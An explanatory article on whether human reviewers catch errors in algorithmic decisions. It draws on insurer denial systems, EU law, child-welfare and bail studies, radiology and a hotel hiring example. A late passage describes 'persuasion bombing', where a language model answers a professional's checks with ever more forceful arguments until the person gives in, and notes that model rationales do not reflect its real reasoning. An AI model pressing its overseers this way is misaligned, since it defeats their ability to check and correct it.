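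The complaint alleges that appeals reversed about 90% of the denials that patients challenged, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, as the insurance-industry newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. People with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal, so the "90% error rate" attached to the case can't be applied to denials that weren't appealed.

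No court has yet decided whether nH Predict was used to refuse coverage. In August 2026 the parties were still arguing over a defence based on regulated premium rates. The families say in their *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that UnitedHealth raised it too late. They have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent other patients as a class. In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Minnesota expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

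### How much a reviewer can read

Time limits a reviewer even when nobody sets a target. If the hotel receives 1,000 applications and gives one recruiter an eight-hour day to review them, she has 28.8 seconds for each applicant, assuming she takes no breaks.

Adults typically read English silently at around 240 words a minute. In 28.8 seconds she could read about 115 words, which is the opening of a covering letter. If opening the file and recording a decision take ten seconds, she has time for about 75. More complete reviews of the same 1,000 applicants would take much longer:

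| What she does for each applicant | Time per applicant | Eight-hour days for 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Reads about 115 words | 28.8 seconds | 1 |
| Reads a 400-word CV | 100 seconds | 3.5 |
| Watches ten minutes of video answers | 10 minutes | 21 |

The average time per file can mislead, because not every file needs the same attention. If 800 applicants plainly lack a required licence and take ten seconds each, the other 200 can have 104 seconds each, enough for a short CV. This works when the recruiter has a quick and reliable way to find the easy files. If she uses the tool's score to find them, the applicants it wrongly marked red get the least of her time.

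Doctors at the American insurer Cigna appear to have spent very little time reviewing some claims before denying them. In 2023, the investigative newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PXDX, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. The system compares the test or treatment on a claim with a list of the conditions for which Cigna accepts it. If they don't match, the system flags the claim, and a company doctor signs the denial. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told the reporters. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, about long enough to read five words.

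One doctor's total provides a rough check that does not depend on the 1.2-second average. According to Cigna's monthly scorecard, she rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even if she did nothing else for about 40 eight-hour working days, she would have had less than ten seconds per claim. Former Cigna doctors confirmed that the scorecard numbers counted denials, but Cigna did not answer detailed questions about them.

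Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that PXDX let doctors reject claims without examining them. It added that these reviews happen after treatment, so they determine who pays but do not stop anyone getting care. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, defended it but contradicted the company by saying that no doctor or nurse reviewed PXDX claims. He said the list simply let Cigna cheaply identify claims it was entitled to refuse.

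If Muney is right about the list, Cigna made the medical judgment when it wrote the list, and the signature added nothing. But many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Maryland's insurance regulator told the reporters that a doctor who was "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have difficulty meeting the state's requirements.

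Reading a patient's file can change the outcome, as it did for Nick van Terheyden of Maryland. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test his doctor ordered because of bone pain, even though the test confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

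The system's savings also depended on quick reviews. Former executives said that processing a denial in the usual way, with a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the claims themselves. Cigna had therefore been paying the smaller claims. When it considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it estimated it would refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously covered, saving about $2.4 million. Many of those denials would not have been worth the cost of a proper review.

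Debbie Day, a former Cigna medical director, alleged that a dashboard scored how long the company's doctors spent on claims and that the scores influenced raises and bonuses. Managed Healthcare Executive's *What We're Reading* reports that Cigna denied using the scores to track individual doctors.

Two Cigna members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, sued the company in California, arguing that it had not given claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require, according to The Hospitalist. Cigna is contesting the case, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. Humana, another insurer that used nH Predict, is defending a suit much like the one against UnitedHealth.

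### What EU law gives the reviewer

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for the reviewer's authority between providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, and deployers, the organisations that use them. Article 14 requires providers to design a system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, interpret its output and stop it. Those people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, and to decide "in any particular situation" to disregard, override or reverse the output, in the words of the European Commission's *Article 14*. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

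These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the act's Annex III, which include recruitment and workplace discipline. The National Law Review points out that a system can count as high-risk even if a human formally makes the final decision. Meaningful human involvement can take an employer's decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but it does not exempt the employer from the AI Act.

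A dashboard with no means of moving a red candidate forward would probably breach Article 14. The 95% agreement target is a harder case. The vendor has arguably done its part by providing an override button, but it is hard to see how a recruiter who faces discipline for using it has the "authority" that Article 26(2) requires. However, neither article mentions targets, a minimum time per file or protection from dismissal, and an employer could argue that a target only measures quality. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, similarly criticises the act for concentrating on providers and not dealing adequately with design and context as causes of automation bias.

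Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Before acting on a match, the organisation must generally have at least two competent people verify it separately. This requirement doesn't apply to decisions to reject job applicants.

The European Union's Platform Work Directive deals more directly with penalties against reviewers. It covers companies such as ride-hailing and delivery apps, and member states must put it into national law by 2 December 2026. Under Article 10(2), platforms must employ enough people to oversee their automated decisions and must give those people the authority to override the decisions. The directive protects them from dismissal, discipline and "other adverse treatment" for doing this work. A platform that punished its reviewers for missing an agreement target would apparently break this rule, and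 cutting their bonuses might also count as adverse treatment.

Article 10(5) adds that a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account. Uber's drivers said no human had made that decision in their cases. Article 10(2) protects people charged with "oversight and evaluation", but the directive doesn't specify whether this includes an employee who only decides individual suspensions under Article 10(5). If national laws leave that open, a platform could assign suspensions to a separate team that lacks the protection given to those who study the system's effects.

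Even a protected reviewer can lack the time to use her authority. *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), in which the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, AP) introduced its guidance that July, warns that time pressure or an unclear system can affect the outcome of a decision. The guidance is about a human's part in making a decision, although the AP calls this "intervention". It gives organisations examples and questions on people, technology and design, process, and governance. During the consultation, one respondent recommended writing down what a reviewer should do when in doubt about the algorithm. Others suggested letting reviewers record their disagreement with it, which would at least leave evidence that they had objected.

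### Blame without control

When a decision goes wrong, the reviewer is often the easiest person to identify. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame and protect the system and its makers, even if that person had little control over what happened. She cites the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the blame fell on the operators, although their control panel had misled them about an open valve.

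Respondents to the Dutch consultation similarly warned that organisations might shift responsibility to individual reviewers for errors that came from wider choices about the system, and that a reviewer's presence can make a system look legitimate while making it harder to hold anyone to account. Some asked for a clearer division of responsibility, including a senior person who answers for the whole process.

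Cigna's doctors are a less clear-cut example. The reporting names the doctor who signed van Terheyden's denial letter and three of her colleagues. The letter does not name the executives who designed the list or the lawyers who, according to a former official, approved it. But the doctors were experienced professionals who signed medical judgments, and the reporting does not show that Cigna prevented them from opening files. They seem to share responsibility with the people who built the process.

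A recruiter has a better excuse for a wrong rejection if she has only 28.8 seconds per applicant and a target for how often to agree with the system. If the employer logs only who clicked "reject", a later investigation will find her name on a thousand decisions. To judge her fairly, the investigator would also need to know the target, how many files she had that day, and any objections she raised.

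## What the reviewer sees, and in what order

Suppose the hotel drops its agreement target and gives the recruiter ten minutes for each applicant, but her screen shows only a name, a score and a red bar. She now has the time and authority to disagree with the tool, but no grounds for doing so. If she overrides it, she will be acting on her mood, a hunch about the name, or the number of people she has already rejected that morning.

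Overrides like these usually make decisions worse. Suppose the tool is right about 80 applicants in 100. If the recruiter reverses ten of its outputs at random, about eight of those were right and two were wrong, so correct decisions fall from 80 to 74. When a decision has two possible outcomes and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overrides help only if more than half of the overridden outputs were wrong. The recruiter therefore needs information that distinguishes the tool's mistakes from its correct outputs. A score just below the threshold is weaker evidence against an applicant than one far below it, but it still gives her no reason to believe the opposite. She might notice a fault that affects everyone, such as every applicant scoring zero one day, but she can't tell which applicant in a normal batch the tool got wrong.

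### What belongs in the file

A useful file gives her several ways to find that applicant:

| In the file | For the hotel applicant | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The original evidence | Her recording, CV and application | A flat voice caused by a weak microphone |
| The system's inputs | The measurements the tool took from the recording | Two minutes of speech that the tool failed to process |
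| Known error rates for similar people | How often the tool wrongly marks down people who speak English as a second language | A red score that deserves less trust than usual |
| Facts the system lacks | A reference from a previous hotel | Three good years on a reception desk |
| Her own account | A note that she recorded her answers while ill | A cause that nobody else could know about |

The first two rows look alike but reveal different faults. If the software garbles a good recording, the recruiter can find the problem only by comparing what the tool received with what the applicant sent. If the recording was already bad, the two will match, and she needs the last two rows. In its draft guidance, the ICO asks for most of this information when someone challenges an automated decision, but not for error rates by group.

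Those rates are probably the hardest item to get. A vendor may publish one accuracy figure for everybody, but a tool that is right 90% of the time overall could be right only 60% of the time for a small group. The recruiter should use the lower figure to decide how far to trust the tool, not as evidence about the applicant. If nobody has measured the rate, she should know that too.

### Child-welfare workers with the wrong scores

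A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, showed what reviewers can do with a good file. Workers on the county's child-protection hotline decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records to score each report from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child will be removed from home or reported again. If the removal score reaches 18 for any child in the report, the screen displays "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

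Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so workers sometimes saw an incorrect score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the workers had seen and the decisions they had made. Their data covered 11,802 referrals and left out calls that the law required the county to investigate.

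The workers did use the tool. They investigated about 45% of referrals both before and after it arrived, but afterwards they chose more of the high-scoring ones. They also noticed many of its mistakes. Among referrals that displayed a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and only about 30% of the rest. They could not see the correct score, so something else in the file must have worried them. The results of the investigations suggest that they were right to worry, since the county offered services to more than half of the investigated families in this band whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

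Workers were worse at catching scores that were too high. Outside the top band, they treated overestimated referrals much like correctly scored ones. They investigated 66% of all referrals marked mandatory and 57% of those the tool had marked mandatory by mistake. The need for a supervisor's approval and workers' fear of leaving a child in danger may each explain part of this.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the file was a key reason for the workers' success. The workers had the caller's account and could open the county's records, where the family's history was still correct even while the tool was receiving zeros. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read those records without a score. Workers hired later might not do as well. The study is limited because it counts a score as wrong if it differs from what a working model would have shown, whether or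 not the score was wrong about the child. Most of the faulty scores were also close to the correct ones.

Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues studied the same Allegheny service in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). According to the summary in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), they found that the tool's decisions alone would have been racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding the tool. *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that access to a risk score reduced unwarranted racial disproportionality in investigations of low-risk children, possibly because it led workers to compare a low-scoring Black child with other low-scoring children. Reviewers need both the score and another source of information, whether they are correcting the tool's errors or using the tool to correct their own.

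### Why most bail judges did worse

Reviewers who have more information than the algorithm do not necessarily make better decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The judges see an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant before trial, and they can override it. By law, they must consider only the risk that the defendant will miss court or commit another crime.

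A judge and an algorithm are hard to compare fairly. A strict judge sees less misconduct than a lenient one because she releases fewer people, and nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. But the city assigned cases to judges roughly at random, so the researchers could use differences between lenient and strict judges to estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved. They then compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have had if it had released the same share of people.

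On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random.

The better judges overrode the algorithm at a similar rate to the others, and for defendants who looked alike on paper. The two groups were also similar in age, politics and years of experience, although the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The better judges' advantage seems to come from how they used information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race.

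In the court data, weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to aggravating risk factors, which predict more. They were also more influenced by other defendants' cases. After hearing that one had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable change in misconduct. Angelova and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, and judges may not describe their own reasoning accurately. Even so, some judges clearly had something useful to add, so the 90% figure doesn't show that human review of bail is useless.

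Two studies that Angelova and colleagues cite are closer to the recruiter's situation. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found that hiring managers who often overrode a recommendation ended up with worse hires. Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that algorithmic predictions did not help professional radiologists make more correct decisions on average unless the radiologists also had contextual information about the patient. An employer therefore has to choose carefully what goes into the file. A former manager's reference will probably help the recruiter, while a home address or date of birth mostly adds a risk that she will overreact to it.

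### Judging the case before seeing the output

When and how a reviewer sees information can change its effect. TIME (2026) describes an experiment in which people used AI to help them think through an issue. Among participants who had enough time, those who used the AI early performed worse: they remembered less, narrowed their thinking too soon and anchored on the model's framing. Those who thought the issue through before using the AI engaged more deeply with opposing views. Judging an applicant is a slightly different task, but a recruiter who sees "low enthusiasm" before playing the applicant's recording will probably find the applicant's voice unenthusiastic.

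A *cognitive forcing* design makes it harder to accept an output quickly. The software may require users to commit to an answer before it shows them the output, make them wait for the output, or show it only on request. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that such designs reduced over-reliance on AI compared with showing an explanation alone. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. An employer that chooses software by asking recruiters which version they like could therefore end up with the one that protects applicants least.

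These designs also take time. If the recruiter needs one extra minute per applicant to record a provisional decision and a reason, 1,000 applicants will take almost 17 more hours, or about two working days. She also has to study each file properly before she records a decision, which removes much of the saving the hotel bought the tool for. If she has only 28.8 seconds for each applicant, changing the order will hardly help, because she won't form much of a judgement in that time.

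The reviewer can also infer a hidden score from how the files reach her. If the dashboard lists candidates from best to worst, she can guess the score from the position. If the hotel sends her only the red files, she knows the tool rated them all red. She can judge independently only if red, amber and green candidates reach her in random order, which means reading some green files that she might otherwise have passed quickly.

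The form of the output matters too. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30 to 40%. The results fit the idea that a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice may expect less blame if the release goes wrong. A red bar probably works in much the same way, by showing the recruiter more forcefully than a plain number would which decision she will have to defend.

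### Explanations that persuade

Many tools now add a written explanation to their output, on the theory that a reviewer can spot a bad recommendation if she sees the reasons for it. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Harvard Business School, tested this on 48 entries to a health-equity competition run by MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. In the study, 72 experts and 156 community screeners decided whether entries were good enough to go on to the next round. Each person worked under two of three conditions: no AI, a pass-or-fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or the same kind of recommendation with a written rationale.

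Screeners with either form of AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry than those without it. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on an objective criterion, including a rationale made no significant difference to whether screeners followed the recommendation. On subjective criteria, which depend on personal judgement, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale, and experts were as susceptible as other screeners.

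The extra agreement did not lead to better decisions. In the team's later paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), which covers 3,002 screening decisions, both kinds of AI help beat humans working alone, but the rationales did not improve quality beyond bare recommendations. In a newer version of the research, as quoted by Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not. Screeners who read the rationales rejected more entries that an independent expert panel thought should advance, and they made fewer correct overrides.

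The panel's opinion doesn't prove that an entry would have succeeded. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and a newer model might give better reasons or equally bad but more persuasive ones.

A rationale of this kind is weak evidence because the model generates it as plausible text, just as it generates the recommendation. It does not report how the model reached its answer. A longer record of the model's "reasoning" does not solve this. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) points to evidence that such records do not faithfully represent the model's computations.

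The mouse-tracking data from the competition suggest that a rationale can help when it gives the screener something to check. Screeners who clicked more on a recommendation to fail an entry on objective grounds were more likely to override it, especially when it came with a rationale. A screener can check an objective claim, such as that an entry has no working prototype, but she can only agree or disagree with the claim that it lacks vision. The pattern may also arise simply because sceptical people click more.

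Other experiments have also mostly found that written explanations add little accuracy. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) varied how persuasive the explanations were in a large experiment and found that people were not meaningfully more or less accurate than when they saw the prediction alone. In exploratory analyses, the more persuasive explanations may have made people slower and worse at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones. In a study of doctors covered by Digital Health Insights, explanations from a language model did not significantly improve diagnoses, but the doctors' confidence matched their accuracy better, so they had a better idea of when to be careful.

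Explanations can also expose a fault the reviewer cares about. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, asked participants to act as lenders with an AI that predicted default. They were more likely to override its profit-maximising advice when an explanation revealed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers. However, when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. A recruiter whose bonus depends on filling vacancies quickly may be similarly uninterested in how the tool reached a score.

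Asking the tool to justify its result is riskier. In an article by MIT Sloan, the researcher Steven Randazzo describes "persuasion bombing", in which a language model responds to a professional's checks with more forceful arguments for its answer, until the person is convinced or worn down. The article recommends checking facts outside the chat. If the hotel's tool has a chat window, the recruiter would do better to open the recording than to ask why the applicant scored badly.

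### What the recruiter's screen should show

These findings suggest a two-stage screen for the hotel. In the first stage, the recruiter sees the job requirements and the applicant's CV, reference and recorded answers. She also sees anything the applicant has added, such as a note about a microphone that kept cutting out. This stage shows no score, colour or label. The recruiter must mark the applicant against each requirement and write a line of reasons before she can open the second stage.

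The second stage shows the score and what the tool measured to produce it, including how much of the recording it failed to process. The tool's error rate for similar applicants appears beside the score, or a statement that nobody has measured it. If the tool took a flat voice as a sign of low enthusiasm, the screen should show "little variation in pitch" and link to the relevant part of the recording. The recruiter can then listen and decide whether the microphone was the cause. A fluent paragraph about a candidate who "seemed disengaged and may struggle to welcome guests" would give her nothing to check, and the competition results suggest it would make her more likely to agree with the tool.

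She can then keep her mark or change it, with the same number of clicks either way, and the system saves both versions with her reasons. If she finds a fault in the tool's inputs, she needs a way to report it, so someone can look for other applicants it affected.

The video is an awkward part of the file because it also shows the applicant's age, skin colour and looks, the sort of thing that seems to have misled the weaker bail judges. The recruiter could mark a transcript of the answers first and play the recording only when she needs to check a measurement. But a transcript can contain errors, especially for people whose accents speech-recognition software handles badly. It also leaves out any warmth in the applicant's voice, which the hotel might reasonably want to hear.

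By the second stage, the recruiter has judged the applicant's answers against the job and read a former manager's opinion of the applicant's work. The label "low enthusiasm" would add only the tool's interpretation of a voice the recruiter can listen to for herself. If the hotel cannot say what the recruiter should do differently after seeing the label, it should leave the label off the screen.

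## Whether reviewers catch errors, and how to test it

Even with a good file, enough time and real authority, the hotel's recruiter may not make its decisions more accurate. That depends on three numbers. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *d* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right outputs that she spoils by overriding them. After her review, the remaining errors are the wrong outputs she missed plus the right ones she spoiled:

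final error rate = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose the tool scores 1,000 applicants and gets 100 of them wrong, so *e* is 10%. The recruiter corrects 40 of those 100 (*d* = 40%) and wrongly reverses 45 of the 900 correct outputs (*f* = 5%). She leaves 60 old errors and adds 45 new ones, for a total of 105 (10.5%), which is 5 more than the hotel would have made by using the tool without her.

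She overrode 85 outputs in total, or 8.5%. A colleague with the same override rate could have done far better:

| For 1,000 applicants | Recruiter | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs corrected, out of 100 | 40 | 85 |
| Right outputs spoiled, out of 900 | 45 | 0 |
| Total overrides | 85 | 85 |
| Errors left after review | 105 | 15 |

The colleague has a *d* of 85% and an *f* of zero, and leaves an error rate of 1.5%. A manager who looks only at override rates cannot tell the two reviewers apart. A very low override rate is slightly more informative because it limits how many errors the reviewers can have corrected. If Polish job-centre staff really overrode only 0.58% of profiles, their overrides fixed at most six profiles in every thousand, however many were wrong.

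Overrides still have to be right more than half the time to help, so *ed* must be greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. With a 10% error rate, the recruiter has to correct wrong outputs at more than nine times the rate at which she spoils right ones. If she spoils 5% of the right outputs, she has to correct more than 45% of the wrong ones. This is harder with a more accurate tool, because at an error rate of 2%, a recruiter who corrected every mistake would still do harm overall if she spoiled more than about 2% of the right outputs.

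The formula counts all errors equally, but an employer may not want to, because wrongly rejecting a good applicant deprives her of a job, while wrongly advancing a weak one gives the hotel an unnecessary interview. The hotel should therefore work out the numbers separately for each kind of mistake. It also needs a standard for what counts as wrong. Hiring decisions don't come with a list of correct answers, so somebody has to define what the job requires before anyone can measure *d* or *f*.

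### Teachers and harsh marks

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave reviewers a task with an answer key. They showed each of 1,339 Greek schoolteachers one student's exercise, already marked 5 out of 10, and a list of which of the student's five answers were correct. In the harsh version, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2. The researchers told about half the teachers, chosen at random, that a colleague had given the 5, and told the rest that an AI system had. Each teacher then gave the exercise a mark of their own.

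The mistake was easy to find, since anyone could count the correct answers. The harsh mark was 3 points from the fair one. When teachers thought a colleague had given it, their own marks were still 1.39 points from the fair one on average. When they thought an AI had given it, the average distance was 1.59 points, or 14% more. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased the distance by 0.30 points, or 22%. For the lenient mark, the label made no detectable difference.

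The teachers' poor correction of both kinds of mark seems more important than the 22% figure, which has had most of the attention. Lenient marks ended up even further from the fair mark than harsh ones, by about 1.9 points under a colleague's name and 1.8 under the AI's. Kindness may explain some of this. In their comments, teachers mentioned pupils who had been ill or had learning difficulties, and said that a good marker allows for such things. Still, a large part of an obvious error remained after professionals reviewed it, whether it was attributed to a colleague or to the AI. The experiment could not measure how often teachers spoil correct marks, because every mark they saw was wrong.

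The AI label had a clear effect among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. *AI blind spot*, Monash Business School's summary of the research, emphasizes these results. But Goulas and colleagues warn that the estimates for some of these groups overlap with those for other teachers, so the results are not a good basis for choosing reviewers by age.

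The researchers think teachers take strictness as a sign that an AI is competent. This explanation is less well supported than the main result, because they asked teachers for their opinion of the grader only after the marking. They call this part of their analysis suggestive. The explanation also fits poorly with their finding that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions.

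The hotel's red score is equivalent to a harsh mark. If the pattern carries over, the recruiter will be most inclined to accept an AI's judgement when a mistake would deny somebody a job. But the teachers were marking an invented exercise in return for a 50-cent donation to charity, and a recruiter who might have to work with the applicant has more reason to be careful.

### Shortlists that look fine one at a time

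In another experiment, reported in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people completed 1,526 rounds of CV screening with the help of a biased tool. The 16 jobs included housekeeper and nurse practitioner. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three people to interview. The researchers gave white and non-white candidates equally strong work histories and signalled race through names and membership of student and cultural associations. They wrote the tool's recommendations themselves to imitate an AI with a chosen degree of racial bias.

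Participants picked white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no recommendations or balanced ones. When the simulated AI favoured one group, they favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time. They followed the bias whether it matched common stereotypes or reversed them, so existing prejudice alone doesn't explain their choices. Previous hiring experience made no difference in an exploratory analysis. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant sometimes followed the bias.

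This kind of failure is hard to fit into the formula. The candidates were equally good, so no single choice was clearly a mistake. A recruiter who checked any one shortlist would find three qualified people on it and approve it. The unfairness appears only when somebody adds up the results of many shortlists, which a recruiter who reviews one file at a time never does.

Participants who first took an implicit association test were 13% more likely to select candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. The test uses how quickly people sort words or pictures into categories to measure unconscious associations, in this case between race and status. Taking it is an easy precaution, but the participants did so immediately before a short task, and a recruiter may not be any fairer months after taking it.

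### Is it the machine they follow?

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) tested in the Netherlands whether people trust a machine more than a person, as the term "automation bias" suggests, and found no sign that they do. In their first experiment, 605 people saw a prediction about a teacher's performance, together with other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. The first group followed the prediction no more than the second did.

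A second experiment, with 904 people, gave the same result. It also tested for *selective adherence*, the tendency to follow an output when it fits a stereotype and disregard it otherwise. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, and again it did not matter whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The statistical evidence for this stereotype effect was thin, because it was significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.042), which looks for an effect in only one direction, but not on a two-sided test (p = 0.083).

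Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then ran the experiment with 1,345 civil servants and did not find selective adherence. They suggested that the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, had made officials more alert to the problem. That is plausible, but the earlier result may also have been partly due to chance. In an American experiment by Green and Chen (2019), people who used a risk score predicted higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white defendants, which gives some independent support for selective adherence.

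In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Sele and Chugunova did find that people deferred more to a machine than to another person. They asked 292 students at ETH Zurich to predict how well people had done in a maths test, using short personal profiles. The students could take an estimate from a statistical model or from another person, and the researchers had chosen human estimates almost identical to the model's. Students adjusted the model's estimates less often than the human ones.

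The students' adjustments lowered accuracy overall. They were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones, and when they did adjust a badly wrong estimate, they tended to change it by less. This should worry an employer who keeps a human reviewer mainly to prevent disasters, because *d* was lowest for the worst mistakes. However, the students had only a short profile to go on, so they had little chance of noticing which estimates were far off. A recruiter with a reference and a recording has a better chance of noticing.

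Together, these experiments suggest that people rely heavily on any answer they are shown, and in some circumstances rely slightly more on one from a machine. Either tendency can lead a recruiter to wrongly reject an applicant, but employers should distinguish between them because they call for different remedies. A warning that "the AI can make mistakes" will not help much if the recruiter would have accepted the same score from a colleague.

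### When a reviewer beats the tool

In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, a small effect. Adding the AI tended to help when people were better than the AI, and adding people tended to hurt when the AI was better. This comparison is demanding because the combination counts as a failure if the AI alone would have done better, even when the AI improves the person's performance. But it is a fair comparison for a hotel that already has the tool and is deciding whether to pay for a reviewer.

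An invented case from In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article for general readers that cites the meta-analysis, shows why the combination can fail. A medical system called DocBot makes the right diagnosis 90% of the time, and human doctors do so 80% of the time. If each diagnosis is a simple yes or no, the doctors' mistakes are unrelated to DocBot's, and a doctor overrides DocBot whenever they disagree, she corrects 80% of its wrong diagnoses and overturns 20% of its right ones. The formula then gives a final error rate of 20%, the same as if she had worked without DocBot. To improve on DocBot, she has to override it only when she has a particular reason to trust her own judgement.

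In the experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), radiologists made two mistakes when using an AI's predictions. They gave the predictions too little weight, and they treated them as independent of their own information. A radiologist and an algorithm that look at the same scan may both be reacting to the same shadow, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A recruiter would make this second mistake if she heard a candidate's flat voice, saw the automated label "low enthusiasm", and counted them as two separate reasons to reject the candidate.

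The best evidence in favour of human review also comes from radiology. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) describes a study by researchers at Northwell Health, a US hospital system, of 32,501 chest scans examined for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Radiologists agreed with an AI tool made by Aidoc in 97.8% of cases. When they disagreed, a later check supported the radiologists in 85.6% of the cases where only the AI had reported a clot, and in 89.8% of those where only the radiologist had.

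That makes about 715 disagreements. If the radiologists were right in 89% of them, they corrected roughly 635 of the AI's errors and introduced about 80 of their own. AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* reports an earlier figure from the same number of scans, with the AI right in 23% of disagreements. Even at that rate, the radiologists corrected more than three errors for each one they introduced.

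The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* uses the Northwell results to argue that companies should invest in experienced people as well as in better models. The results support that for this task. The radiologists were specialists who could examine the scan themselves, so they could do the whole job without the tool, whereas few recruiters are equipped to judge a stranger's enthusiasm unaided.

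The figures also leave *d* unknown. They show how good the overrides were, but checking disagreements cannot find the errors that the radiologist and the AI both made. If, for example, both had misread 1% of the scans they agreed on, that would add about 318 mistakes, and the radiologists would have caught only two thirds of the AI's errors.

In another hospital comparison, the algorithm made fewer errors than the radiologists. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* compares an algorithm's findings with attending radiologists' reports on scans of 3,316 patients from 2018 to 2020. Of 717 patients with a clot, the algorithm missed 23 and the radiologists missed 60. The algorithm also raised 2 false alarms, and the radiologists raised 9. By these counts, the algorithm was right in 69 of the 94 disagreements, or 73%, compared with between 11% and 23% for the AI at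 Northwell. A hospital can't assume that either result applies to it, because its algorithm, radiologists and method of settling disagreements may all differ.

Professional training doesn't guarantee that reviewers will catch errors either. In an experiment covered by Digital Health Insights, doctors failed to notice that a treatment did nothing, although patients recovered at the same rate with or without it. The doctors also seemed no better at spotting an AI's classification errors than lay people in an earlier experiment.

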